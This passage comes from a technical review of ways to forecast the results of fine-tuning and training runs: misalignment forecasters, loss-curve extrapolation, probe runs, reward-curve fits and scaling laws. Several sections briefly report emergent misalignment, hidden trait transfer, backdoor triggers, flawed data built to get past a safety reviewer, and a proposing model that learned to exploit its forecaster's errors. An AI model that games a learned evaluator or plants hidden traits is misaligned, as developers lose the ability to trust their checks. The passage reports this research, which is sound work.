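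Giving the four signals to GPT-5.6 Sol in its prompt worked nearly as well as the regression for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.785. The regression's main advantage was better calibration.

### Which signals matter

The next table shows the results when the regression uses only some of the signals. The first column covers all test questions, the second compares only questions about the same failure mode, and the third compares only questions about the same dataset. The four-signal result is slightly below 0.801 because the team fitted these versions to less data.

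| Signals | All questions | Same failure mode | Same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| Base rate and prior rate | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| All except coherence | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.842 |

The base rate predicts well which failures will emerge from a dataset, because some failures are common after many kinds of fine-tuning. But it is the same for every dataset, so its AUROC within a failure mode is exactly 0.5, and it can't help a developer choose between datasets. Reading the data raises the AUROC within a failure mode from 0.70 to 0.80.

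The forecaster predicts which failures a given dataset will cause just as well without reading the data (last column). The language models apparently detect that a dataset is harmful in general, and the base rate then determines which failures they rate as most likely. This fits emergent misalignment, in which narrow flaws in the data lead to broad misbehaviour. In the team's fine-tuning runs, a dataset's breadth score correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged.

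A developer who has already chosen a model and worries about one failure needs to compare datasets for that model and failure. The base rate and the prior rate are then constant, so only the reader's scores can distinguish the datasets. The published results don't isolate this comparison, because the questions about each failure mode include several target models. The forecaster's accuracy for this common decision is unknown.

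### Why the untrained model's answers say so little

The prior rate alone had an AUROC of only 0.410, partly because it doesn't depend on the dataset. A model has the same prior rate whether the developer plans to train it on astronomy or on flattery.

The prior rate also varies little, because untrained models pick the misaligned option only about 3% of the time. Chen and colleagues had removed any question on which one of three frontier models chose that option more than 20% of the time. With those questions removed, a wrong answer likely reflects misalignment rather than confusion, but the untrained models also differ less from one another.

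The remaining differences point in opposite directions. Failure modes with a higher prior rate emerge more often, but the base rate already captures this. Within a single failure mode, the models in which it emerged tended to start at a slightly lower rate. Much of this is because the team scored the outcome as the increase from the starting rate, and a model that happens to start low has more room to increase.

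Adding the prior rate raised the AUROC within a failure mode from 0.50 to 0.70, although it had predicted poorly alone. But within a failure mode the prior rate can only rank the five test models against each other, and with so few models the ranking could be partly luck. When the team allowed for results from the same dataset not being independent, the prior rate's weight was no longer statistically significant.

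A better signal about the model could be very useful. The team estimated that 33% of the variation in outcomes came from the dataset, 19% from the model and 8% from the failure mode. The other 40% came from noise in the outcomes and from how particular models responded to particular datasets, which none of the four signals measures.

### How far the benchmark result applies

The benchmark covers only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Each model had a single training recipe, chosen without regard to misalignment, so the forecasters never had to predict the effect of a different learning rate or more passes over the data. Those choices can matter a great deal, as in the earlier experiment where a lower learning rate removed most of the misalignment. The forecasts also cover multiple-choice answers, which may differ from the model's behaviour in open conversation.

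The 426 test questions are not fully independent, because they come from only 27 fine-tuning runs and six of the nine test datasets are versions of UltraChat. Repeating the analysis with 200 random choices of held-out models and datasets gave AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. The forecaster did better than chance every time, but its accuracy depended considerably on the models and datasets.

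The forecaster doesn't train the target model, but Chen's team fitted it to 2,336 outcomes from 154 earlier training runs. Accuracy stopped improving at around 1,000 outcomes, but the team had selected these at random from the whole set. A developer with fewer runs would have less variety in models and datasets, and might get less accurate forecasts from the same number of outcomes.

The purpose-built datasets may also make the auditor look better than it is. The auditor, GPT-5, had also approved each flawed answer as containing an identifiable failure, so the benchmark favours failures that GPT-5 can recognise.

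### Forecasting the results of research

Developers also want to know whether a training method will improve performance. Researchers have tested whether language models can forecast this from a description of the experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models summaries of two research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took the pairs from conference papers and used 6,000 for training and 1,585 for testing.

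GPT-4.1 was right on 51.9% of the test pairs when it could search for related papers. Fine-tuning it on the outcomes of past ideas raised its accuracy to 77%. As with Inkling, fine-tuning the model on its own reasoning didn't help. Fine-tuning on outcomes raised the older GPT-3.5-turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so outcomes seem to help most when a model has already learned about the field.

The scoring may understate GPT-4.1's initial forecasting ability. The team asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and counted the pair as wrong if the two answers conflicted. If the answers conflicted on 20% of pairs, for example, the initial accuracy of 51.9% would mean that GPT-4.1 was right on 65% of the rest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more consistent answers.

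On 45 difficult pairs about language models, the system scored 64.4% and a majority vote of five expert researchers scored 48.9%, a difference of seven correct answers. The system's lead over the best researcher on each topic was only two answers. The comparison shows that experts find the task hard, but 45 pairs are too few to establish how much better the system is.

### Adding the results of past runs

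A developer who can't fine-tune a forecaster can put past results in its prompt. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Opus 5, which forecast how much a proposed change would improve a training recipe or another part of a system. Across five kinds of experiment, adding past results raised the average Spearman correlation between forecast and actual gains from 0.51 to 0.77. If the values follow a bell curve, that is roughly equivalent to picking the better of two changes 79% of the time instead of 68%.

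Two of the five involve training an existing model further. In one, a small model learns maths from its own output, and in the other, a larger model learns to write code by reinforcement learning. The table compares the language model's Spearman correlations with those of two standard statistical methods that used the same past results.

| Experiment | Past runs | Language model, no past runs | Most similar past runs | Linear regression | Language model, with past runs |
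|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Code | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

A linear regression fitted to 180 past runs achieved most of the improvement without a language model. With only 34 runs, the regression did no better than the language model alone, and a language model given past results did clearly better. Language models may therefore be most useful when a developer has some past runs but too few to fit a regression well.

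On the maths experiments, past results also reduced the average error from 1.58 to 0.91 percentage points. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. Repeating the same training run 21 times gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.59 points, so even a perfect forecaster would miss by about 0.5 points on average.

In one pre-training experiment, past results mattered more than the choice of language model. The team compared 13 models, and the worst model given past results did slightly better than the best model without them. Letting Claude Opus 5 reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it past results at the lowest reasoning setting raised it to 0.89.

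Results from other models also help, though Wang and colleagues tested this only for pre-training, where using these results raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. Such results can also mislead. In one case, the method based on similar past runs forecast that a change to the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) would improve the target model, because it had usually helped other models. But the target model already used that type of optimiser, and the change made it worse. Claude Opus 5 forecast the decline almost exactly from the description alone.

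### When developers choose by the forecast

A forecaster can become less accurate once its forecasts are used to choose experiments. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose changes to how small models are trained from scratch. They rewarded each proposal according to the gain forecast by a second model, GPT-6 Sol, which had the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt. To check the forecasts, they ran proposals for models and training budgets that they had kept out of the proposing model's training.

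At first, the forecaster ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly. After 128 training steps, it ranked only 37% correctly, which is worse than guessing. The proposing model had learned to make the kinds of proposal that the forecaster overrated. For example, the forecaster wrongly expected a change to the amount of text per training step to help one family of models. By step 64, that change appeared in 79% of the training proposals for that family.

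The team largely solved this by periodically testing some of the highest-rated proposals and adding the results to the forecaster's prompt. Accuracy then stayed between 61% and 69%. After the overrated change made the model worse in five of seven real tests, the forecaster started to predict that the change would be harmful. Testing randomly selected proposals worked less well, partly because the first random batch did not reveal this error.

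These experiments concern training from scratch, but the same thing could happen with fine-tuning data. A developer who keeps editing a dataset until the forecast looks safe may be selecting for harm that the forecaster fails to predict. The forecaster's accuracy on ordinary datasets wouldn't reveal this. Lin and colleagues could measure the decline because they kept running the proposing model's latest proposals and comparing the real gains with the forecasts.

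### Results the forecaster may already know

A language model's training data may include the results it is supposed to forecast. If someone asks whether training on insecure code will make a model misaligned, the forecaster could repeat the result of the well-known paper that found this. A correct answer would then be weak evidence that the forecaster can judge a new dataset.

Wen and colleagues kept the model from having already read the results it was asked to forecast. Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, and the search tool returned only papers from before then. Authors also tend to publish methods that beat older ones, so a forecaster could do well just by picking the newer idea. To check for this, the team compared accuracy on pairs in which the newer idea had won with accuracy on pairs in which it had lost, and found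 that the two were similar.

The system scored 63.6% on 35 ideas whose results had never been published, well below its 77% on published ideas. It may have benefited from some regularity in published work, or the unpublished ideas may have been harder to compare.

Using new experiments avoids the problem more reliably. Chen's and Wang's teams both ran their own, so the forecasters couldn't have read the outcomes. AlignmentForecastBench will lose this protection if future models train on its data, which are now public. A company's own unpublished runs would make a better test, especially if the company also recorded its failures. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict the output of machine-learning programs, and it includes failed runs because a forecaster trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where a warning would be most useful.

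### Effects that don't show in the text

A forecaster that reads the data can't detect an effect that leaves no trace in the text, such as the preference for cats that student models learned from number sequences. Information about how the developer made the data could help. A forecaster told that a copy of the target model wrote the numbers could raise its estimate of the risk that some trait would transfer. If it were also given that copy's prompt, which expressed a love of cats, it could name the trait. It would still need information about the training method to predict the size of the effect. The auditor in Chen and colleagues' system receives only the dataset, with no information about who wrote the text or why.

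AlignmentForecastBench doesn't test this situation. Its flawed answers are meant to get past a safety reviewer, but someone looking for the flaw can find it. The auditor also searches for backdoors, where an unusual word or phrase triggers bad behaviour, but none of the benchmark's datasets is designed to contain one. Chen and colleagues list deliberately obscured datasets among the cases that still need testing.

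Some datasets have flaws that leave detectable traces, but language models tend to miss them. In the persona-vector experiments, for example, activations identified some real conversations that increased a trait even after a language model had filtered the data. For open-weight models, a developer could add the projection difference as a fifth signal in the regression and use completed runs to check whether it improves the forecasts.

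## Extrapolating from the first part of a training run

Most forecasts made from the data alone ignore the learning rate and other training settings. One way to account for them is to start the run as planned, stop after a short while, and forecast the rest from the results so far. The simplest method extends the run's own loss curve. Others also use results from finished runs.

### Fitting a curve to early losses

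Training loss usually falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A curve fitter assumes a formula with this shape, such as a power law:

$$L(t) = L_\infty + a\,t^{-b}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps and $L_\infty$ is the level that the loss approaches. The constants $a$ and $b$ set how far above that level the loss is and how fast it falls. The developer fits $L_\infty$, $a$ and $b$ to the early losses, then calculates the loss at the final step.

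Suppose the loss is 2.0 at step 100, 1.7 at step 200 and 1.5 at step 400. Under a power law, each time the number of steps doubles, the drop in loss is a fixed fraction of the previous drop. The drops here are 0.3 and 0.2, so the fraction is two-thirds. The next two drops would be about 0.13 and 0.09, so the forecast loss is 1.37 at step 800 and 1.28 at step 1,600, and it never falls below 1.1.

This calculation goes wrong if the early losses come from learning-rate warmup. Most runs start with a learning rate near zero and raise it over the first steps, so the loss falls slowly at first and then faster, whereas a power law falls fastest at the start. In an invented run with 100 steps of warmup, the loss might start at 2.00 and reach 1.96 at step 20, 1.86 at step 40 and 1.61 at step 80. The last two drops are 0.10 and 0.25, so the second is 2.5 times the first. The calculation then gives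 a loss of 0.99 at step 160 and −0.58 at step 320, although a loss can't be negative. Someone who saw only the first 20 steps might instead wrongly conclude that the model couldn't learn from the data.

The usual solution is to leave the warmup out of the fit. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024), which models pre-training loss, replaces the step count with the sum of the learning rates so far. Because losses during warmup are hard to predict, it calculates this sum as if the rate had been at its peak from the start. The formula also has a term for the extra drop in loss that tends to occur when the learning rate declines later in the run. A plain power law fitted before that decline would miss this drop.

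Warmup can also change which of several runs is ahead. A longer warmup may hurt early results but help later ones, so the best warmup for a short run may not be the best for a long one. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) fits a formula for the loss to three short runs and uses it to choose the warmup for runs of up to 128,000 steps. This worked better than copying the warmup from the best short run.

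### Learning from completed runs

In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) don't assume a formula for the curve. They describe each planned run with 24 numbers and train a predictor on the results of completed runs. Fourteen of the numbers describe the dataset, including its size, the share of near-duplicates, the share of unusual examples and the untrained model's perplexity on the text. The other ten come from a probe run of 100 steps with the planned settings:

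- Three describe the loss: its starting value, how fast its logarithm falls and how much it fluctuates.
- Three describe the gradients, which give the direction in which each step changes the weights. They measure the gradients' size, how many of their components are near zero and how well successive gradients agree.
- Four describe the model after or during the probe: how far its weights have moved, how much small random changes to them raise the loss, how many activations are near zero and how much worse the model has become on an unrelated task.

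Gradient agreement is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of consecutive steps. If the examples contradict each other, consecutive steps may push the weights in different directions, which makes the similarity low.

The predictor consists of gradient-boosted trees. It starts from the average score of past runs. A small decision tree then sorts the runs into groups using a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than half the examples are near-duplicates, and the predictor moves each group's forecast a small part of the way towards that group's actual average. For example, if the average score is 45 and a group of runs with unstable losses averaged 25, the first tree might lower that group's forecast by 5% of the difference, from 45 to 44. Later trees do the same for the errors that remain. Many small corrections are less likely to fit accidents in the data than a few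 large ones.

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA over 1,300 times and tested the resulting models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They made the training datasets from public collections of instructions and answers by taking between 500 and 25,000 examples, selecting particular subjects, or adding up to 20% wrong labels. The table shows the results on 370 held-out runs.

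| Forecast | Typical error (points) | Correlation | Within 1 point | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early extrapolation | 7.43 | 0.90 | 11.2% | 32.8% |
| Untrained model's perplexity | 6.58 | 0.92 | 8.6% | 32.8% |
| 14 dataset descriptors | 3.50 | 0.99 | 14.9% | 49.3% |
| 10 probe measurements | 3.38 | 0.99 | 19.8% | 55.6% |
| Slope of the probe's loss | 3.33 | 0.98 | 29.9% | 67.5% |
| ProxyLM | 2.11 | 0.99 | 40.7% | 85.8% |
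| TuneAhead, all 24 numbers | 1.47 | 0.99 | 50.0% | 95.1% |

"Typical error" here means the root-mean-square error. ProxyLM, the strongest competitor, forecasts from the scores of much smaller models, which it can combine with facts about the dataset.

Early extrapolation did badly, but the team tested a weak version of it, a straight line through the validation loss over the first 100 steps. The result doesn't show how well a power law or a more sophisticated curve fitter would have done.

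The slope of the loss alone forecast the scores about as well as all ten probe measurements together, so the other nine may add little when a developer doesn't have the dataset descriptors. Combining the descriptors with the probe helped much more, reducing the error from about 3.4 to 1.47. By comparison, simply averaging two forecasts with independent errors of about 3.4 would leave an error of about 2.4. It would be useful to try the descriptors with only the slope added, since several of the other measurements need extra tests of the model.

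TuneAhead's lead was smaller on other tests. Its error was 2.17 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 2.54 for ProxyLM. On a smaller set of runs that trained models to summarise conversations, TuneAhead's error was 2.67 and ProxyLM's was 2.74.

The predictor can also show which measurements lowered a forecast. For one run forecast to fail, these included an unstable loss and a near-duplicate score of 0.77, about twice the median for successful runs. The team lowered the learning rate, changed the optimiser's settings and removed duplicates and unusual examples. The model's score rose from 20.2% to 48.7%. They made all these changes at once, so the result doesn't show which suspected causes were real.

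### How much the spread of scores matters

As in the persona-vector experiments, a wide spread of outcomes makes the correlations in the table look stronger. The published errors and the share of variation explained imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. Fewer than half the held-out runs scored above 50%, and the failed run just described scored below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test.

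If the errors stayed the same size but the forecasts' spread shrank to a sixth, leaving differences of around 3 points, early extrapolation's correlation would fall from 0.90 to 0.33 and TuneAhead's from 0.99 to 0.89. If typical differences were only 1 point, TuneAhead's correlation would be 0.56. TuneAhead would still be useful then, but it would often put two similar runs in the wrong order.

The error of 1.47 points may also be lower than a developer would see in practice. TuneAhead forecast the average score of three runs with different random seeds, which is less noisy than the score of a single run. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 1 point, the error for a single run would be about 1.7. TuneAhead also split the runs at random, so the predictor probably learned from other versions of the datasets it was tested on. Scores for a dataset from a new source could be harder to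 forecast.

### Why a new model needs its own completed runs

TuneAhead was less accurate on two other models, with errors of 5.02 points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (400 runs) and 3.75 points on Qwen2-0.5B (450 runs). ProxyLM's errors were still larger, at 6.76 and 4.00 points. Luo, Long and colleagues attribute TuneAhead's lower accuracy on these models to having fewer runs, which is plausible, but the models differ in other ways too.

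Each model had its own predictor, so these results don't show that a predictor can transfer from one model to another. Transfer is doubtful because a starting loss of 1.5 might be high for one model and low for another, and the size of the gradients depends on the model's design and number of weights. A predictor trained on one model's probes could easily make wrong predictions from another's.

The completed runs can use more compute than the forecasts save. In the team's example, ten runs take about 30 GPU-hours, so 400 would take about 1,200, or 3,600 with three random seeds each. Doing that many runs makes sense for a company that will fine-tune the same model hundreds of times, but not for a developer with ten candidate datasets.

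The predictor may also need new runs when the training settings change. The experiments used only LoRA, with a few learning rates and batch sizes. The exact learning rates are unclear, because the paper lists values from 0.00001 to 0.00003 in one place but reports results for 0.0002 and 0.0003 in another. Developers should therefore test the method on a few of their own runs before reusing it.

### How much a longer probe can help

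A longer probe can remove only part of a forecast's error. In *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, Luo, Wang and Tang (2026) split the expected squared error after $c$ steps into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(R \mid I_\infty)]}_{\text{intrinsic limit}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(R \mid I_c) - \text{Var}(R \mid I_\infty)]}_{\text{removable by more probing}}$$

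$R$ is the final score, $I_c$ is everything the forecaster knows after $c$ steps, and $I_\infty$ is everything they would know after watching the whole run. The equation describes the best possible forecaster, so a real one would make additional errors.

The second part shrinks as the probe gets longer. The team use standard results about noisy optimisation to argue that, once training has settled down, this part can't shrink faster than a power law, $Kc^{-\alpha}$. Suppose $K = 100$, $\alpha = 1$ and the intrinsic limit is 4 squared points. After 100 steps, the second part is 100/100 = 1, so the total is 5 and the typical error is 2.2 points. Making the probe four times as long, at 400 steps, only lowers the total to 4.25 and the typical error to 2.1.

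The best length depends on what a step costs. If $\lambda$ is the cost of a step and $\gamma$ converts cost into squared error, the total of error and cost is lowest at

$$c^\star = \left(\frac{\alpha K}{\gamma\lambda}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+1}}$$

If the developer in the example thinks a step is worthwhile only if it reduces the squared error by at least 0.01, the best length is $\sqrt{100/0.01} = 100$ steps. If the uncertainty shrinks more slowly, with $\alpha = 0.5$, the best length is 292 steps.

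The team tested this by repeating fine-tuning 1,500 times for each task and probe length and measuring how much the results varied. On tasks such as SST-2 (classifying film reviews as positive or negative), the uncertainty disappeared within a few steps, so the data and the model had already nearly determined the outcome. On tasks such as GSM8K (school maths problems), the uncertainty fell slowly because the training curves had long flat stretches. Where the labels were noisy or ambiguous, much of the uncertainty remained however long the probe was.

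TuneAhead's results on MMLU also show diminishing returns from longer probes. Its prediction error fell from 3.50 points with no probe to 1.47 with a 100-step probe. Doubling the probe to 200 steps raised the share of forecasts within 2 points of the actual score only from 82.5% to 82.8%, while the average time rose from 7.8 to 12.1 minutes. On a task like GSM8K, 100 steps could be too few.

A fixed number of steps also covers a different share of each run. With batches of 32, a 100-step probe goes through a dataset of 500 examples more than six times, but with batches of 8 it covers only 3% of a dataset of 25,000. Forecasts may be easier for the smallest datasets because by step 100 the model has already learned much of what it will learn.

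The intrinsic limit is hard to interpret. Luo, Wang and Tang define it as the uncertainty left after watching the whole run, and link it to noisy labels and poor matches between model and data. But if watching the whole run includes seeing the final weights, the effect of noisy labels would already be visible, and the only uncertainty left would be randomness in the test itself. In practice, they estimate the limit as the level where the variability of the results stops falling as the probe gets longer.

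Finding that level requires repeated runs, so a developer can't calculate the best probe length for a new task from the formula alone. A task's category can also change with the model or the learning rate. The main practical use is to explain a bad forecast. If results vary just as much after a longer probe, a better predictor or more probing is unlikely to help.

### Forecasting from the first fifth of a run

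Language models can use a training run's settings and code, as well as its early curve, to forecast the rest of the run. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps, using a benchmark of 682 real training runs called Tea Leaves. A forecaster is given the first 20% of a run's curve, its settings, a description and parts of the training code, and predicts the curve at eight later points. The benchmark has 150 runs each of pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, plus 232 shared by individual users and groups on the Hugging Face Hub.

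Zhao and colleagues compare each forecast with repeating the last value seen. For each run, they divide the forecast's average error by the average error from repeating that value. The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of these ratios. For instance, if the forecast's average error is 0.04 and repeating the last value gives 0.10, the ratio is 0.4 and the skill score is 0.6. A perfect forecast scores 1, repeating the last value scores 0, and a forecast worse than that scores below 0.

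| Type of run | Best language models | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, loss | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning, loss | 0.63–0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly reward | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Shared by the community | 0.31 | 0.07 |

For at least the loss curves and the community runs, the curve fitter is LC-PFN, a neural network trained to extend learning curves. Its input is only the numbers, with no information about the experiment. On fine-tuning losses, the language models' skill of 0.65 means that their error is 35% of the error from repeating the last value. The figure for LC-PFN is 45%, so the language models' error is about a fifth lower.

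Language models differ widely in how well they predict rewards. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.35. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been among the best at predicting fine-tuning losses, but it scored −0.15 on rewards, which is worse than assuming that the reward would stay where it was.

The low scores on community runs seem to come mostly from poor records. These runs had about 7 recorded points in each 2% of training, compared with 59 in the curated runs. Zhao's team removed points from the curated curves and added similar noise, which reproduced 95% of the gap between the two sets in how well even a curve fitted in hindsight could do. Recording the loss more often adds almost no overhead and could make later forecasts much better.

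Language models also require less of the run. On a subset of the loss curves, the two strongest language models scored 0.51 and 0.54 from the first 10% of the run, and a little over 0.6 from the first 20%. LC-PFN scored 0.18 and 0.48 from the same portions. From the first 5%, LC-PFN's error was more than twice that of repeating the value at 20%, though this is a hard baseline to beat because it uses a value from later in the run.

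These scores measure how well a forecaster predicts the training curve, not how good the finished model is. Even if the forecaster correctly predicts that reward will rise, the model may be earning that reward in ways the developer didn't want. TuneAhead needs far more completed runs, but it forecasts a test score directly.

### What descriptions and past runs add

A description of the experiment helps most when the early curve is misleading. When warmup took up most of the early curve given to Claude Opus 5, adding the description and code reduced its error by about a third. The description and code also raised its skill on reinforcement learning from 0.33 to 0.43. They helped some models and hurt others on loss curves.

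Zhao's team also tested changes that the early curve couldn't reveal. They trained 72 small models from scratch, and in half of them the code froze some of the weights after the first 20% of training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of each run and picked the better one in all 36 pairs that differed only in this change. Choosing whichever run was ahead at 20% was right 46% of the time. But all 36 pairs involve the same code change, so they are much weaker evidence than 36 different judgements would be.

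Examples of similar runs helped more consistently. Adding the complete curves of the three most similar runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%. These examples excluded runs from the same sweep as the run being predicted, which differ from it only in settings such as the learning rate. The benefit depended on having enough past runs to find close matches. A collection of 1,726 runs gave the full benefit, while the gain from a collection of 17 was small and could have been chance.

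The benefit doesn't depend on using a language model. FT-PFN, another neural network for extending curves, scored 0.82 when given the same three runs, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For a developer with good records, finding the right past runs may matter more than the choice of forecaster. Letting the language models run code and search the literature added little by comparison, changing their skill by at most 0.11 at 2 to 18 times the cost.

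A developer can also train a forecaster on past runs. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 918 runs did about as well as Claude Opus 5 on loss curves. Some of the runs it was trained on were related to the test runs, but it also did well on 129 runs that didn't yet exist when it was trained, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.74. Training didn't help with predicting rewards. A 9-billion-parameter version, given the curves and settings, scored −0.08 when trained on the original runs and −0.64 when trained on the largest set.

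### Runs that fail

Forecasters are poor at predicting that a run is about to collapse, which would be the most valuable warning they could give. Zhao and colleagues compared 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones. With 2% of the run left before the failure, the best language models separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73. With 10% left, this fell to between 0.61 and 0.67. LC-PFN did no better than chance even shortly before the failure.

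The team then used the forecasters as alarms that could stop a run at any of several checkpoints. When they allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general method, boosted trees using statistics from the curve, caught 41% of the failures. Language models with the full description caught 36%. One simple alarm did better, but it measured the same quantity the team had used to label 38 of the failures.

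An alarm like this would be hard to use if failures are rare. If 50 of a developer's 1,000 runs were going to fail, the alarm would catch about 20 of them and stop 190 healthy runs, so nine out of ten alarms would be false. A better warning may require information that the curve doesn't contain, such as the model's gradients or samples of its answers.

### Reward curves in reinforcement learning

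Forecasts of reinforcement learning can be much more accurate when the developer uses a longer stretch of training and measures progress carefully. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit an S-shaped curve to the share of problems the model solves:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the compute used so far, and $R_0$ is the success rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the rate approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the rise is. An S-shaped curve suits a success rate because the rate can't rise above 100%, and the team found that this curve gave more stable fits than a power law.

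The curve makes it possible to forecast that one recipe will overtake another. Suppose both recipes start at 0.20 and have $B = 1$. Recipe X has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half its gain at 1,000 GPU-hours. Recipe Y has a ceiling of 0.65 but needs 4,000 to reach half its gain.

| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 4,000 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 16,000 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

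A developer who compared success rates at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose X and end up with the worse model. Khatri and colleagues found real examples of this. Using larger batches and letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens rather than 14,000 both made training slower at first but raised the ceiling.

To test the forecasts, the researchers fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of several runs and extended them to 16,000. For their largest run, of an 8-billion-parameter model, they extended a fit from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. The actual results closely followed the forecasts. Three repeats of the same recipe gave performance ceilings that varied by about 0.02, so a smaller difference between the ceilings of two recipes could be due to chance.

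These forecasts had several advantages over those in Tea Leaves. The team usually had data from half the run rather than a fifth, and they left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. They also measured success on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each, which is much less noisy than the reward on each training batch. But a forecast that requires half the run can save at most half of that run's compute. The larger saving comes from rejecting recipes with low ceilings before using them for a much bigger run.

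The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the forecasts cover performance on familiar kinds of question. Results on a separate maths competition also improved with more training, but the fits don't directly predict scores on new tasks or misbehaviour that appears late in training.

Extrapolation also works only for recipes that remain stable. Some of the settings that Khatri's team tried became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, and the team did longer runs only with settings that had proved stable. The formula can only rise towards its ceiling, so it would predict continued improvement even for a run that was about to collapse.

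## Running a smaller or cheaper version of the training

A developer can also do a complete run more cheaply by using fewer examples, a smaller model, or LoRA instead of full-parameter fine-tuning. This run goes through every stage of the planned training, whereas a probe run stops while the learning rate is still high, and it produces a model that the developer can test for anything. To forecast the full run from the result, the developer needs to know how the result changes with the amount of data, model size or training method.

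### Training on part of the data

Scaling laws are formulas for how loss falls as a model gets more data, parameters or compute. For a fixed model trained on $D$ examples, the usual formula is a power law:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{B}{D^\beta} + E\right)^\alpha$$

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this curve is steepest at the start and can only get flatter. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, found that fine-tuning curves have a different shape. They fine-tuned 30 models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters on translation, summarisation and a mixture of instruction tasks, using between 200 and 1.6 million examples. The loss fell slowly at first, then faster, and only later followed a power law. They call the slow start the pre-power phase. Earlier studies had mostly missed this phase because they used at least about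 100,000 examples.

Their explanation is that pre-training has already taught the model something about the task, so the first few hundred examples add little. The rectified scaling law represents this knowledge with a constant, $D_l$:

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^\beta} + E$$

$E$ is the loss the model would reach with unlimited data, $\beta$ sets how quickly new data help, and $B$ adjusts the starting loss. $D_l$ is in the same units as $D^\beta$, so with $\beta = 0.5$, a $D_l$ of 50 corresponds to 2,500 examples.

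The next table shows the loss of two invented models that follow this law, both with $B = 100$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Model X has $D_l = 50$ and $E = 1.0$. Model Y has learned more about the task before fine-tuning, with $D_l = 100$, but its loss has a higher limit, $E = 1.4$.

| Examples | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.67 | 2.31 |
| 400 | 2.43 | 2.23 |
| 1,600 | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| 6,400 | 1.77 | 1.96 |
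| 25,600 | 1.48 | 1.78 |
| 102,400 | 1.27 | 1.64 |

A developer who compared the models on 400 examples would choose Y, which ends up much worse. X's loss falls by 0.24 from the first row to the second but by 0.34 from the third to the fourth, and a plain power law can't fall faster later on like this. Lin's team found a real case in which Cerebras-GPT-256M looked best on about 10,000 examples but LaMini-GPT-124M did best on the full dataset.

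The rectified law fitted the measured losses with an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the plain law, and both have four constants. But this was a fit to the whole curve, including the large runs that a developer wants to avoid. For forecasting, the team did better with a simpler method, which they call Accept then Stop:

1. Fine-tune the model on the largest subset the budget allows, then on half of it, then a quarter, and record each loss.
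2. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of the number of examples.
3. Keep halving the data and adding points until a new point is far off the line, which suggests that it belongs to the pre-power phase.
4. Extend the line to the full dataset.

All the halved runs together take at most as much compute as the first one. With 1/512 of the data, the line's forecasts had an average correlation of 0.66 with the models' actual results, compared with 0.59 for the rectified law and 0.52 for the plain law. If the full dataset had 1.6 million examples, 1/512 is 3,200, and halving that down to 200 gives only five points to estimate four constants, while a line has only two constants. In the invented example, a line through the first two rows forecasts final losses of 1.67 for X and 1.95 for Y. Both are too high, but the order is right.

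The table compares the line with ranking the models by their loss on the subset. Each cell gives two correlations with the actual results, first for the line and then for the subset loss.

| Share of data | Instruction tasks | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.91, 0.61 | 0.99, 0.94 | 0.99, 0.93 |
| 1/64 | 0.61, 0.29 | 0.86, 0.65 | 0.92, 0.81 |
| 1/512 | 0.46, 0.16 | 0.62, 0.35 | 0.91, 0.65 |

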